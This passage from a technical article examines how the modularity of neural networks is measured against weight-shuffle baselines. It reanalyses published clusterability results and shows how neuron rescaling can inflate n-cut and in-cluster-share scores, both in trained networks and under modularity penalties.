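If the positions of the weights were random, the trained network would be one more shuffle, equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ places in the ranking. With 50 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is $1/51$, or about 0.02. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, warn against the more obvious formula $b/m$, which gives zero when the trained network comes first. With 50 shuffles and a threshold of 0.02, that formula would produce false positives 3.9% of the time.

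Fifty shuffles are enough for one network but not for a large set. If we test 80 networks with 50 shuffles each, we should expect one or two to beat all their shuffles by luck. The simplest correction divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by 80, and a p-value can't get that low with fewer than 1,599 shuffles per network. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026), which compares the wiring of a larval brain with random networks, increased the number of random networks from 50 to 1,000 for finer resolution.

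The shuffles also have to be independent of each other. The detailed tables in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* give p-values based on 320 shuffles, so any multiple of 1/321 up to 1 should be possible. But the reported values, such as 0.003, 0.034, 0.065 and 0.097, all differ by multiples of 10/321. The most likely explanation is that there were only 32 different shuffles, each counted ten times. In that case, the smallest p-value in the tables should be 0.03, not 0.003. The paper's main results used other samples, which may not have this problem.

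A z-score should not be converted into a probability using the normal distribution, because the shuffled networks' scores can be far from normal. The same 2020 paper reports some distributions with two peaks and others with long tails, and explains neither.

### Results for fully connected networks

Filan and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons on MNIST, five networks for each training method. They measured their modularity before and after pruning 90% of the weights. One method was dropout, which sets randomly chosen neurons to zero at each training step. Two others were $L_1$ regularisation, which penalises the absolute values of the weights, and $L_2$ regularisation, which penalises their squares. All the networks reached about 98% accuracy. The z-scores below are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

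| Training | Pruned? | N-cut | Shuffles' n-cut | Approximate z | Networks below all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | no | 10.02 | 10.17 | −4 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | no | 9.97 | 10.30 | −3 | 5 of 5 |
| $L_1$ | no | 9.06 | 6.50 | +18 | 0 of 5 |
| $L_2$ | no | 9.64 | 9.39 | +4 | 1 of 5 |
| Plain | yes | 8.88 | 9.18 | −10 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | yes | 8.35 | 9.25 | −23 | 5 of 5 |
| $L_1$ | yes | 10.06 | 2.72 | +22 | 0 of 5 |
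| $L_2$ | yes | 8.34 | 8.60 | −3 | 3 of 5 |

Pruning lowered the average n-cut of the plain networks by 1.14, but it also lowered the n-cut of their shuffles by 0.98, so most of the improvement came from sparsity alone. The remaining gap of 0.30 is only about 3% of the score. Still, all five networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their shuffles, which would happen by chance about three times in a billion.

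Dropout had a larger effect, which is surprising because randomly removing inputs during training might be expected to spread each neuron's connections widely. Results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, followed the same pattern, with 8.11 for pruned networks trained with dropout and 9.13 for their shuffled versions.

The two kinds of clusterability diverge widely in the $L_1$ networks. Before pruning, these networks had the best n-cut of any method, yet their shuffles scored far better still. Filan and colleagues do not explain this, but fragmentation may be the cause. $L_1$ leaves a few heavy weights among many tiny ones. In the trained network, the heavy weights have to form working paths from input to output. Shuffling scatters them, leaving small groups of neurons connected to almost nothing else, and each such group forms a cluster with an n-cut near zero. If so,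 the shuffles' score of 2.72 is a poor baseline, and the result does not show that $L_1$ makes networks unusually hard to divide into clusters.

Networks trained without $L_1$ regularization can also be less clusterable than their shuffles. In the 2020 experiments, which used four clusters, five of ten pruned networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images were less clusterable than each of their shuffles.

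### Results for convolutional networks

The small convolutional networks had three convolutional layers of 64 channels. Of the 80 measurements that Filan and colleagues made on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, only 13 fell below all 50 shuffles, and 10 of those came from unpruned networks with $L_2$. None of the measurements taken after pruning did. Pruned plain networks on MNIST scored 10.46, which was worse than their shuffles (10.03) but better than untrained networks.

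VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 reliably scored better (lower) than their shuffled versions only when trained with both dropout and pruning. These networks scored 6.34, compared with 7.98 for their shuffles, and the difference was significant for all five networks. With $L_2$ regularization added, the scores were 6.14 and 7.99, and the difference was significant for four of five networks. Plain VGGs without pruning scored 8.19, worse than the 3.82 of their shuffles.

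Filan and colleagues also measured six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, using 100 shuffles for each.

| Network | N-cut | Shuffles' n-cut | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 ± 0.02 | 5.0% | 0.01 |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 ± 0.04 | 4.2% | 0.01 |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 ± 0.28 | 7.2% | 0.01 |
| ResNet-34 | 6.318 | 6.375 ± 0.001 | 0.9% | 0.01 |
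| ResNet-50 | 4.125 | 4.185 ± 0.001 | 1.4% | 0.01 |
| Inception-V3 | 2.906 | 2.938 ± 0.007 | 1.1% | 0.02 |

All six networks differ significantly from their shuffles, but by small margins. The z-score is a poor guide to the size of the difference. ResNet-34 has a z-score of about −57 and a difference under 1%, while ResNet-18 has a z-score of about −2 and the largest difference in the table. Inception-V3's low n-cut probably reflects its design, which already has parallel branches. Its shuffles keep those branches and score almost as low. The comparison also uses only one copy of each network, so the p-values don't measure how the results would vary with retraining.

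### Random labels and memorised images

To test whether gradient descent could produce the gap without any learning, Filan and colleagues trained networks on images of random pixels, each with a random label from 0 to 9. With 60,000 such images, the networks could not learn the labels and stayed at 10% accuracy. Before pruning, their n-cut was 10.29, no better than that of untrained networks. After pruning it was 9.34, compared with 9.33 for the shuffles. None of the ten networks had a lower n-cut than all its shuffles. Training for 1,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 20 made no difference.

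They then reduced the set to 3,000 random images, few enough to memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout reached 100% accuracy and were more clusterable than their shuffled versions, with an average of 8.75 against 9.15. The ten trained with dropout averaged only 21% accuracy, and six were more clusterable than their shuffled versions. Clusterability therefore seems to arise when a network fits its data, and not from gradient descent or pruning alone.

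The memorisation result also limits what relative clusterability can mean, because it shows that a network can be more clusterable than its shuffled versions even when the task has no obvious subtasks for groups of neurons to divide up. With random labels the gap was 0.41, compared with 0.30 for plain MNIST networks, though the two experiments used different training schedules, so the sizes are not strictly comparable. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) examines the separate question of whether the clusters specialise.

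### Tasks with separable parts

Filan and colleagues also trained networks on tasks that could sensibly be divided into parts. They squeezed two MNIST digits side by side into one image. In the "same" version, both digits belong to the same class, and the network must output that class. In the "diff" version, the digits are chosen independently, and the network must output the last digit of their sum. Here a network might benefit from reading each digit with a separate group of neurons and combining the results at the end.

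After pruning, the "same" networks scored 8.92 against 9.04 for their shuffles, and the difference was significant for three of the five. The "diff" networks scored 8.46 against 9.18, and the difference was significant for all five. The effect was much smaller with Fashion-MNIST, where the gap grew only from 0.35 to 0.41 and the "diff" networks had the worse absolute n-cut. The "diff" tasks are also harder (92% accuracy instead of 99% on MNIST), so difficulty could explain part of the change. Checking whether the clusters follow the left and right halves of the image would test the intended explanation directly.

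The gap was larger on a regression task. The network received two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and had to output 512 polynomials, all sums of the same few terms such as $x^2y$, so it could compute each term once and combine them at the end. The five pruned networks without a regulariser scored 8.01, against 9.30 for their shuffled versions, and each scored lower than its own shuffles.

Networks trained on both digits and pictures of vertical lines had an n-cut of 7.96, between the 7.36 for lines alone and the 8.88 for digits alone. If clusters came from different parts of a network handling different kinds of input, the mixed networks should have scored lower than both. In the 2020 version, networks trained on mixtures of MNIST and CIFAR-10 did score lower than those trained on either alone, so the evidence on this idea is inconsistent.

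### Which connections survive, and where the heavy weights go

In a pruned network, a full shuffle changes both which neurons are connected and where the heavy weights lie. To separate the two, one can shuffle only the non-zero weights, which keeps the connections fixed. *Determinants of hyperparameter robustness in connectome reservoir computing* (2026) defines this shuffle for maps of brain wiring as permuting the non-zero values among their existing positions.

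Bertamini, Calamita and colleagues (2026), in *Is Newborn Wiring Special?*, show how to divide a z-score accordingly. If $\bar n$ is the average score of the non-zero shuffles,

$$\frac{s-\mu}{\sigma} = \frac{\bar n-\mu}{\sigma} + \frac{s-\bar n}{\sigma}$$

The first term on the right measures the effect of which connections exist, and the second measures the effect of how the weights are assigned to those connections. Averaging over shuffles matters because a single shuffle added about one unit of noise to each term in their brain networks.

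Filan and colleagues plotted some representative networks and concluded that pruning leaves a clusterable pattern of connections, and that the placement of the weights makes the network more clusterable still. The full tables in *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* are less uniform. These are the averages over ten pruned networks each, with four clusters:

| Data and training | Trained | Full shuffles | Non-zero shuffles | Below all non-zero shuffles |
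|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain | 2.00 | 2.04 | 2.07 | 7 of 10 |
| MNIST, dropout | 1.84 | 2.04 | 1.90 | 9 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, plain | 1.88 | 1.99 | 1.94 | 0 of 10 |
| Fashion-MNIST, dropout | 1.73 | 2.02 | 1.79 | 7 of 10 |

In networks trained with dropout, the pattern of connections accounts for two thirds to three quarters of the gap. In the plain MNIST networks, the connections are slightly less clusterable than random ones, and the whole gap comes from where the large weights are. No plain Fashion-MNIST network is more clusterable than all of its non-zero shuffles.

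None of these comparisons can detect the effect of weight signs, because the graph omits them. *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks* (2025) compared two ways of randomising trained networks. Both left the distribution of connections per neuron unchanged, but only one preserved accuracy, and the paper attributes the difference to the arrangement of positive and negative weights. Two networks could therefore have the same n-cut even if only one is accurate.

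### What shuffling does about rescaling

The shuffle baseline controls for one kind of neuron rescaling but not another. The argument for this is mathematical, and nobody seems to have measured how much the second kind matters in trained networks.

Rescaling every neuron in a hidden layer by the same constant multiplies each weight matrix by a single number, which has the same effect before or after shuffling. If the weights were in random positions to begin with, they still are, so the trained network is no more likely than before to have a lower n-cut than its shuffles. In the small network with layer weights of 10, 0.1 and 1, all the weights within a matrix are equal, so every shuffle is identical to the original. They all have an n-cut of 0.05, and the p-value is 1. Whole-layer rescaling can still change the size of a real gap between the n-cuts of the trained network and its shuffles,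 because it changes how much each matrix contributes to the n-cut.

Comparing a trained network with its untrained version does not fully rule out rescaling as the reason for a lower n-cut. Increasing all the weights by the same factor cannot lower the n-cut, but training can also enlarge some layers more than others, and that alone can lower it.

Rescaling single neurons is a different matter, because shuffling mixes the weights of different neurons and so evens out their norms. Take a network with 256 inputs, 256 hidden neurons and 256 outputs, all weights equal to 1 and no biases. Every hidden neuron does the same thing, and no division into two clusters has an n-cut below 1. Now rescale half the hidden neurons by $c = 2$ and the other half by $c = 1/2$. The first half has incoming weights of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5, and the second half has the reverse. Put the first half in a cluster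 with the inputs and the second half in a cluster with the outputs. For a general constant $t$ in place of 2,

$$\text{n-cut} = \frac{2}{t^2+1}$$

which is 0.40 for $t = 2$. In the shuffles, every hidden neuron has a mixture of 2s and 0.5s on both sides, and no such division exists. A random-matrix estimate puts the n-cut of every two-way division of a typical shuffle above 0.9. The rescaled network would therefore beat all its shuffles easily, although it computes exactly what it did before and has no modules.

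The in-cluster share $C$ has the same weakness. In a 256-by-256 matrix of ones between two hidden layers, with two equal clusters fixed in advance, rescaling can double the outgoing weights of cluster a's senders and the incoming weights of its receivers. $C$ then rises from 0.50 to 0.68, while its value in the shuffled matrices stays at 0.50 with a standard deviation of about 0.002, so the z-score is about 100.

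Since these networks probably kept the scales that training gave them, rescaling could account for some of the gaps. The random-label experiments do not rule this out, because networks that learn nothing may also keep the nearly equal norms of their starting weights, whereas learning could create both unequal norms and real clusters. But rescaling leaves the pattern of connections unchanged, so it cannot explain the part of the gaps that comes from that pattern.

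### Removing the remaining freedom

The most direct repair is to put the trained network and every shuffle into the same normal form. The order of the steps matters:

1. Put the trained network into normal form, leaving the biases out of the norms.
2. Shuffle the weights of this normalised network.
3. Put each shuffle into normal form again, since shuffling makes the norms slightly unequal.
4. Cluster and score all of them.

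We need to normalise the weights before shuffling them. The raw weights of the rescaled example are a mixture of 2s and 0.5s, and their shuffles remain uneven if we normalise afterwards. Normalising first makes all the weights within each matrix equal, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is 1, as it should be for a network with no structure.

The alternative is a baseline that keeps each neuron's norms. Network neuroscientists already use a similar baseline that preserves each node's strength, the total weight of its connections. *A spectrum of routing strategies for brain networks* describes one method, which first rewires the network while keeping each node's number of connections, then assigns the original weights at random. It then repeatedly permutes the weights to minimise $\sum_i |s_i - r_i|$, where $s_i$ is node $i$'s original strength and $r_i$ its strength in the random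 network. This last step uses simulated annealing, in which the rule for accepting changes becomes stricter over time. Milisav, Bazinet and colleagues (2024) report in *A simulated annealing algorithm for randomizing weighted networks* that their version outperforms other rewiring algorithms and works for directed and signed networks.

For a ReLU network, the shuffle would need to preserve the sum of squared weights in each row and column of each matrix. In the example with 256 hidden neurons, every shuffle then reproduces the original, so the false result disappears. In general the baseline still depends somewhat on scale, because rescaling changes which weights are available to shuffle, so it is best to start from the normal form here too. The test is also stricter, since it doesn't count structure that consists only of some neurons having stronger connections than others.

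Both repairs need checking, as Bertamini and colleagues found with brain networks. A popular shortcut for preserving strength did so less accurately than annealing, with a correlation of 0.88 instead of nearly 1. For the same five adult brains, the apparent advantage over random networks was 12.1 standard deviations with the shortcut and 3.4 with annealing. Part of the problem was that they scaled every network to the same largest eigenvalue. The shortcut's networks started with unusually large ones, so the scaling weakened their connections more.

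Normal forms could cause a similar distortion. If a normal form fixes the norms of incoming weights, the scale left over in the last matrix may differ between the trained network and its shuffles. Scaling every matrix in the trained network and its shuffles to the same total weight before clustering removes this difference.

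## Training with a modularity penalty and checking what it changed

A modularity penalty makes the score part of the training loss, and gradient descent can lower that loss by rescaling neurons instead of separating the clusters. Researchers can use a conservation law for ReLU networks to check for this rescaling during training.

### What training on the task conserves

For a hidden neuron $i$, let $p_i^2$ be the sum of its squared incoming weights and squared bias, and $q_i^2$ the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The conserved quantity is the difference

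$$\Delta_i = p_i^2 - q_i^2$$

Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026) prove in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks* that gradient flow on the task loss keeps every $\Delta_i$ constant in any feedforward ReLU network, including networks with skip connections. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, and the law holds exactly only in that limit.

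Suppose we rescale neuron $i$ by $c = e^{s_i}$. The task loss $L$ does not change, so its slope with respect to $s_i$ is zero. Written out at $s_i = 0$, with $w$ for incoming weights (and the bias) and $v$ for outgoing ones, this means

$$\sum_{\text{in}} w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} - \sum_{\text{out}} v\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = 0$$

Under gradient flow, each weight changes at the rate $-\partial L/\partial w$. The difference $\Delta_i$ therefore changes at a rate of $-2$ times the left-hand side, which is zero.

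Nurisso and colleagues also note that no two networks with the same values of $\Delta_i$ differ only by rescaling. Gradient flow on the task loss alone therefore cannot turn a network into a rescaled version of itself.

### How a penalty breaks the law

Now let the training loss be $L + \lambda R$, where $R$ is a penalty and $\lambda$ its strength. The same calculation gives

$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt} = -2\lambda\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial s_i}$$

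The task loss does not appear because its slope in this direction is zero. If $R$ is rescaling-invariant, its slope is also zero and $\Delta_i$ stays constant. Otherwise, the penalty generally moves $\Delta_i$ in whichever direction lowers $R$, and the task loss does not counteract this.

Weight decay, the usual penalty on squared weights, is a simple case. With $R$ equal to the sum of all squared weights and biases, rescaling neuron $i$ changes only its own terms, $e^{2s_i}p_i^2 + e^{-2s_i}q_i^2$, and the slope at $s_i = 0$ is $2\Delta_i$. Writing $\kappa$ for the strength of the decay,

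$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt} = -4\kappa\,\Delta_i$$

so the difference shrinks exponentially towards zero and the network approaches its balanced form. If weight decay and a modularity penalty act together, the two pushes cancel at $\Delta_i = -(\lambda/2\kappa)\,\partial R/\partial s_i$. Weight decay therefore limits the drift, but a strong modularity penalty can still hold neurons far from balance.

Real optimisers take finite steps, so with step size $\eta$, ordinary gradient descent on the task loss changes $\Delta_i$ at each step by $\eta^2$ times the difference between the squared gradients of the incoming and outgoing weights. Adam, which Filan and colleagues and Golechha and colleagues both used, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so the terms that cancel under gradient flow no longer cancel. Rescaling still leaves the task loss unchanged under any optimiser,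 but a change in $\Delta_i$ under Adam does not by itself show that the penalty caused it.

The differences are still worth logging, along with those from a second run that starts from the same weights but has no penalty. The ratio $p_i/q_i$ is easier to read than $\Delta_i$, because $\Delta_i$ also grows when all the weights grow. Rescaling a neuron by $c$ multiplies its ratio by $c^2$. One can also compute the modularity score at each checkpoint from both the raw weights and a normal form. If the raw score improves while the normalised one does not change, the network is only changing its scaling.

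### The eigenvalue penalty

N-cut is awkward to use as a penalty because it depends on a partition, which changes in jumps. Filan and colleagues instead penalise eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, which change smoothly with the weights. These eigenvalues were written as $\lambda$ in earlier sections, but here they are $\mu_1 \le \mu_2 \le \dots$ because $\lambda$ now stands for the strength of a penalty.

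A small $\mu_2$ guarantees that a good division into two groups exists. Take every group of neurons that holds at most half the total volume, and let $h$ be the smallest fraction of edge weight that leaves any such group. The Cheeger inequality states that

$$\frac{\mu_2}{2} \le h \le \sqrt{2\mu_2}$$

Filan and colleagues cite an extension of this result by Lee and others to more than two groups. The sum $\mu_1 + \dots + \mu_k$ is also a lower bound on the n-cut of any division into $k$ clusters. In the small network with equal weights, this bound is 0.5 and the best split has an n-cut of 0.67. With cross-connections of 0.1, the bound and the n-cut of the a/b split are both 0.18.

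To take the gradient, they replace $L_{\text{norm}}$ with the symmetric matrix $D^{-1/2}LD^{-1/2}$, which has the same eigenvalues. The derivative of an eigenvalue with respect to a symmetric matrix is $uu^{\top}$, where $u$ is the eigenvector of length 1, provided that no other eigenvector shares the eigenvalue. The chain rule then leads back to the weights. Their derivation fills a page, but the result has a short form. If $f$ is the corresponding eigenvector of $L_{\text{norm}}$, scaled so that $\sum_i d_i f_i^2 = 1$, then

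$$\frac{\partial \mu}{\partial |w_{ij}|} = (f_i - f_j)^2 - \mu\,(f_i^2 + f_j^2)$$

This derivative is positive when two connected neurons have very different numbers in the eigenvector, so the penalty shrinks their connection, and negative when the numbers are alike, so the penalty enlarges it. In the small network with cross-connections of 0.1, the derivative of $\mu_2$ is 0.28 for each weight between an a and a b, and −0.028 for each weight inside a cluster.

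The penalty can start to improve the score of a network that has no modules, just by rescaling its weights. In the network with twelve weights of 1, the second eigenvector follows depth, and the derivative is 0.063 for each weight of the middle matrix and −0.031 for each weight of the outer two. Gradient descent therefore shrinks the middle matrix and enlarges the others. Because all the weights are equal, this step lies entirely along rescaling directions, so the gradient of the task loss would not oppose it. By the formula above, $\Delta$ rises at a rate of $0.375\lambda$ for each neuron of the first hidden layer and falls at the same rate for each neuron of the second.

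Filan and colleagues prevent this by resetting each hidden neuron's incoming norm to $\sqrt{2}$ after every gradient step. A smaller loophole remains because the reset doesn't apply to output neurons, so the last weight matrix can still grow. Enlarging that matrix changes the outputs, but if a classifier already gives the right answers, it makes them more confident, which lowers the usual classification loss. Training could then lower both the classification loss and the modularity penalty by enlarging the last matrix. Reporting the total weight of each matrix would show whether this happens.

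### What the eigenvalue penalty achieved

Filan and colleagues believed that the eigenvalues took too much computation for large networks, although they later traced much of that computation to a coding problem. They tested the penalty on MNIST images reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, using networks with three hidden layers of 64 neurons, or about 12,000 weights. They trained ten networks with a penalty of strength 0.1 on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues, and ten with no penalty. Each network trained for 10 epochs, then for 10 more with pruning. The last column shows how many networks scored lower than all 50 of their shuffles.

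| Penalty? | Pruned? | N-cut | Shuffles' n-cut | Test accuracy | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 10.02 | 10.04 | 95.7% | 2 of 10 |
| yes | no | 8.93 | 8.14 | 95.9% | 1 of 10 |
| no | yes | 7.11 | 7.43 | 93.4% | 4 of 10 |
| yes | yes | 5.51 | 6.31 | 89.6% | 7 of 10 |

Filan and colleagues conclude that the penalised networks are more clusterable in both absolute and relative terms, with little loss of accuracy. The relative gain appears only after pruning. Before pruning, the penalty lowered the networks' n-cut by 1.09 but lowered that of their shuffles (the same weights in random positions) by 1.90, so the penalised networks were less clusterable than their shuffles. The most likely explanation is that the penalty mainly made the sizes of the weights more uneven, which also lowers the n-cut of a random arrangement.

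After pruning, the n-cut fell by 1.60 and the shuffles' n-cut fell by 1.12, so about 70% of the improvement again appears in the shuffles. The remaining gap grew from 0.32 to 0.80, and more networks passed the test, but the error rate on test images also rose considerably, from 6.6% to 10.4%. Part of the gain could reflect networks that learned less of the task. Comparing them with unpenalised networks of the same accuracy would show whether this is so.

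The experiment also cannot show what the reset contributed, because the paper reports neither a penalised run without it nor an unpenalised run with it. Two more groups of ten small networks would fill both gaps:

| | No reset | Reset after every step |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | reported | missing |
| Penalty | missing | reported |

The missing group in the top row isolates the reset's effect on training and on the score. Comparing the two groups in the bottom row shows how much rescaling the penalty causes when nothing prevents it.

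Instead of resetting the weights, one can compute the penalty from a normalised copy of them and take the gradient through the normalisation. All rescaled versions of a network have the same normalised copy, so rescaling does not change this penalty, and the penalty conserves $\Delta_i$ under gradient flow. This also avoids interfering with Adam, whose running averages of past gradients no longer match the weights after a reset.

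### Training for the in-cluster share

Golechha and colleagues apply their penalty to much larger models, because the in-cluster share $C$ takes only one pass over each weight matrix. Their procedure is:

1. Train on the task alone for some number of steps. The number made no difference to their results, so they usually set it to zero.
2. Divide the neurons on both sides of each chosen matrix into $k$ contiguous blocks of equal size, and pair the blocks up.
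3. Train on the task loss minus $\lambda$ times the sum of the $C$ values, with the blocks fixed throughout.

They also tried forming the blocks from weights whose gradients moved together. This gave a slightly higher $C$ at the start, but the advantage disappeared during training. They use $k = 4$ in most experiments and describe the results as stable across values of $\lambda$. The main text gives $\lambda = 40$, but the appendix's table of settings lists 20.

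The models range from a network for MNIST with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, through a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10, to the language models GPT-2 small, Pythia-70m and Gemma-1B. They also include a one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 113, which reportedly solved the task with every component completely clusterable. If that means a $C$ of exactly 1, rescaling alone cannot account for it, because no rescaling removes a connection.

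For GPT-2 small, they raised $C$ for one matrix at a time until $C$ stopped improving or the model's performance began to suffer. Matrices leading into a layer's hidden neurons reached higher values than those leading out, except in the first layer. For Pythia-70m, they report $C$ after two epochs of further training with the penalty. Before this training, $C$ was 0.60 with two clusters and close to chance with four or eight.

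| Clusters | C after training | Estimated share of absolute weight still crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.983 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.966 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.946 | 39% |

The last column is an estimate that assumes the weights inside and between clusters have distributions of the same shape. With four clusters, three quarters of the connections run between clusters. If the squares of those weights make up 3.4% of the total, a typical one is about 11% as large as a typical weight inside a cluster, but there are three times as many weights between clusters as inside them. A $C$ of 0.966 can therefore leave a quarter of the absolute weight between clusters. The published table lists no loss or accuracy for these scores, so readers cannot tell from it how training for modularity affected performance.

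Neither the main text nor the appendices describe anything that prevents rescaling. The appendix refers to code that had not yet been released, which could contain a safeguard. The settings listed for the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks don't include weight decay, which would at least have limited the drift.

For this penalty, the rate of drift has a simple form. Take a hidden neuron $i$ that sends its output into the penalised matrix. Let $S$ be the matrix's total squared weight, $n_i$ the part that belongs to neuron $i$'s connections, and $C_i$ the share of that part that stays inside the neuron's cluster. Then

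$$\frac{d\Delta_i}{dt} = -4\lambda\,\frac{n_i}{S}\,(C_i - C)$$

A neuron whose outgoing connections are more clustered than average gets larger outgoing weights and smaller incoming ones, and a less clustered neuron gets the reverse. In the earlier example, two hidden neurons send 90% and 50% of their squared weight to their own clusters. With incoming norms of 1, $C$ is 0.64, and $\Delta$ for the first neuron falls at a rate of $0.37\lambda$. With $\lambda = 40$ and a learning rate of 0.001, $\Delta$ falls by 0.015 per step of plain gradient descent, which adds up quickly when the squared norms are close to 1.

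The pressure on each neuron is weaker in a wide layer. In a 64-by-64 matrix of random weights whose neighbours are of similar size, a rough calculation puts about 3% of the squared length of $C$'s gradient along rescaling directions, so at the start of training the penalty mostly changes individual weights. But those changes can raise the task loss, while rescaling leaves it unchanged, so the small rescaling component may matter more as training goes on. Nobody seems to have measured it.

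### Telling the two apart in a penalised matrix

Rescaling can push $C$ close to 1, but it leaves traces that a researcher can check in a few lines of code. Suppose a matrix has four equal clusters on each side and all its weights are equal. Scaling up one cluster's connections by $t$ on both sides gives

$$C = \frac{t^4 + 3}{(t^2 + 3)^2}$$

and reaching 0.97 takes $t = 14$. One of the four clusters then holds about 97% of the matrix's squared weight. If the clusters of a penalised matrix hold roughly equal shares, rescaling of this kind did not produce the high $C$.

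A ratio of averages gives a more direct test. With equal-sized clusters and no zero weights, define

$$G = \exp\left(\operatorname{mean}_{\text{inside}}\log|w_{ij}| - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{between}}\log|w_{ij}|\right)$$

$G$ is the geometric mean size of connections inside the clusters divided by the geometric mean size of connections between them. Rescaling adds one constant to the logarithms of the sizes in each row and another to those in each column. Every row and column contributes in the same proportion to both averages, so the constants cancel and $G$ does not change.

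The middle matrix of the small network has $G = 1$ when all its weights are 1. After the rescaling that raised $C$ from 0.5 to 0.98, the weights are 100 and 1 inside the clusters and 10 and 10 between them. The geometric mean is 10 in both groups, so $G$ is still 1. When the connections between clusters are really weaker, with weights of 0.1, $G$ is 10. For a random 64-by-64 matrix with four clusters, $G$ differs from 1 by only about 4% by chance.

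$G$ suits the fixed equal blocks of Golechha and colleagues, but geometric means are very sensitive to weights near zero, where the difference between 0.001 and 0.00001 rarely matters. $G$ is therefore better as a check on whether a rise in $C$ is real than as a training objective.

### Starting from clusters instead of penalising

Filan and colleagues also built clusters into the starting weights and then trained as usual. They gave each hidden neuron one of $c$ tags at random. They multiplied each weight between neurons with different tags by $\beta < 1$, and each weight between neurons with the same tag by $1 + (1-\beta)(c-1)$, which keeps the average absolute weight the same.

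The settings for fully connected networks were $c = 10$ and $\beta = 0.6$, which give factors of 0.6 and 4.6. Before training begins, connections within a tag therefore carry 46% of the absolute weight and 87% of the squared weight between hidden layers. Training uses no penalty, so it does not favor rescaling.

The gains were larger than for the eigenvalue penalty, though the networks also differed. Pruned MNIST networks scored 5.75, compared with 9.20 for their shuffles and 8.88 for pruned networks with ordinary starting weights. Without pruning, the networks scored 8.72 and their shuffles 10.07. In both cases, all five networks scored lower than all their shuffles, and test accuracy did not fall. On Fashion-MNIST, the pruned networks scored 6.27 and their shuffles 9.07.

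It is unclear how much training contributed to this. With ten tags, about a tenth of the connections between hidden layers join neurons with the same tag, and the pruning method keeps the largest tenth of the weights, so pruning the untrained networks would already have removed mostly connections between different tags. The published tables do not give n-cuts for these networks before training, with or without pruning. Without those measurements, the result shows only that clusters built into the starting weights survive training without hurting accuracy, not that training makes use of them.

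The method did much less for convolutional networks, where Filan and colleagues used a milder $\beta$ of 0.8. For MNIST, the unpruned score improved only from 10.69 to 10.53, and no pruned network scored better than all of its shuffled versions. In their conclusion, they also mention failing to induce clusterability in convolutional networks by regularisation, but they give no figures.

### Penalties on wiring length

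Another family of penalties gives each neuron a position and penalises long connections more than short ones, much as long nerve fibres use more of a brain's resources. The penalty is smaller when strongly connected neurons are close together, so clusters form. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) build on one such method, brain-inspired modular training (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023). They apply it to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards.

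For a connection of length $d_{ij}$, their penalty is

$$\lambda \sum \log\big((d_{ij} - d_s)\,|w_{ij}| + 1\big)$$

where the constant $d_s$ adjusts how much length counts relative to size. The logarithm favours a few large weights over many small ones. At unit length, two weights of 1 cost 1.39 and a single weight of 2 costs 1.10, whereas an $L_1$ penalty would charge 2 in both cases. Every so often, the program also takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and swaps their positions with others if this lowers the cost. A swap lowers the penalty without touching a single weight, but it is harmless, because positions play no part in the modularity score.

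The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons and moved an agent around small grids. After training with the penalty, Soligo and colleagues removed weights smaller than 1% of the largest in their layer and trained the networks further without the penalty. In two tasks with moving obstacles, strong penalties produced groups of neurons with no connections between them. At the strength where modules first appeared, the average return fell by 11.4% and 12.5% in these tasks. It fell by 0.8% in a third task, in which the agent had to reach the right key. The average return here equals the success rate. The final networks had about 90% to 97% fewer parameters.

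Rescaling cannot produce groups that share no connections, so the change in structure at the strongest settings is real. At weaker settings, rescaling could still affect the results if the hidden neurons are ReLUs, because the 1% cut-off and the paper's isolation score (the fraction of absolute weight inside each module) both depend on the scaling. Networks of this kind often use tanh, which does not have this rescaling symmetry.

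### Can rescaling lower an L1 or wiring cost?

Rescaling can lower the $L_1$ penalty, but only to a minimum. Suppose a neuron's incoming weights have a total absolute size of $a$ and its outgoing weights $b$. Multiplying the incoming weights by $c$ and dividing the outgoing weights by $c$ changes their penalty from $a + b$ to $ca + b/c$. The minimum is $2\sqrt{ab}$, at $c = \sqrt{b/a}$, where both sides contribute equally. If the penalty also multiplies each absolute weight by the connection's length, $a$ and $b$ become sums of these products, and rescaling can shrink the weights on a neuron's long connections while enlarging those on the short connections on its other side.

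One example is a ReLU neuron with 32 incoming and 4 outgoing connections, all with weights and lengths of 1 and $d_s = 0$. A neuron in the last hidden layer of a network like that of Soligo and colleagues has this many connections when there are four possible actions.

| Penalty | Cost before | Lowest cost by rescaling | Constant that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 36.0 | 22.6 | 0.35 |
| Logarithmic | 25.0 | 12.6 | 0.125 |

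Rescaling alone can halve the logarithmic cost of this neuron. But both costs are convex in the logarithms of the rescaling constants, so under gradient flow the neurons settle at a definite scaling, and any further fall in the cost must come from changes other than rescaling. With N-cut, the eigenvalues and $C$, there is often no scaling at which the neurons settle. The rescaling-only control is also exact for a wiring penalty. It compares the penalised network's cost with the lowest cost the unpenalised network can reach by rescaling.

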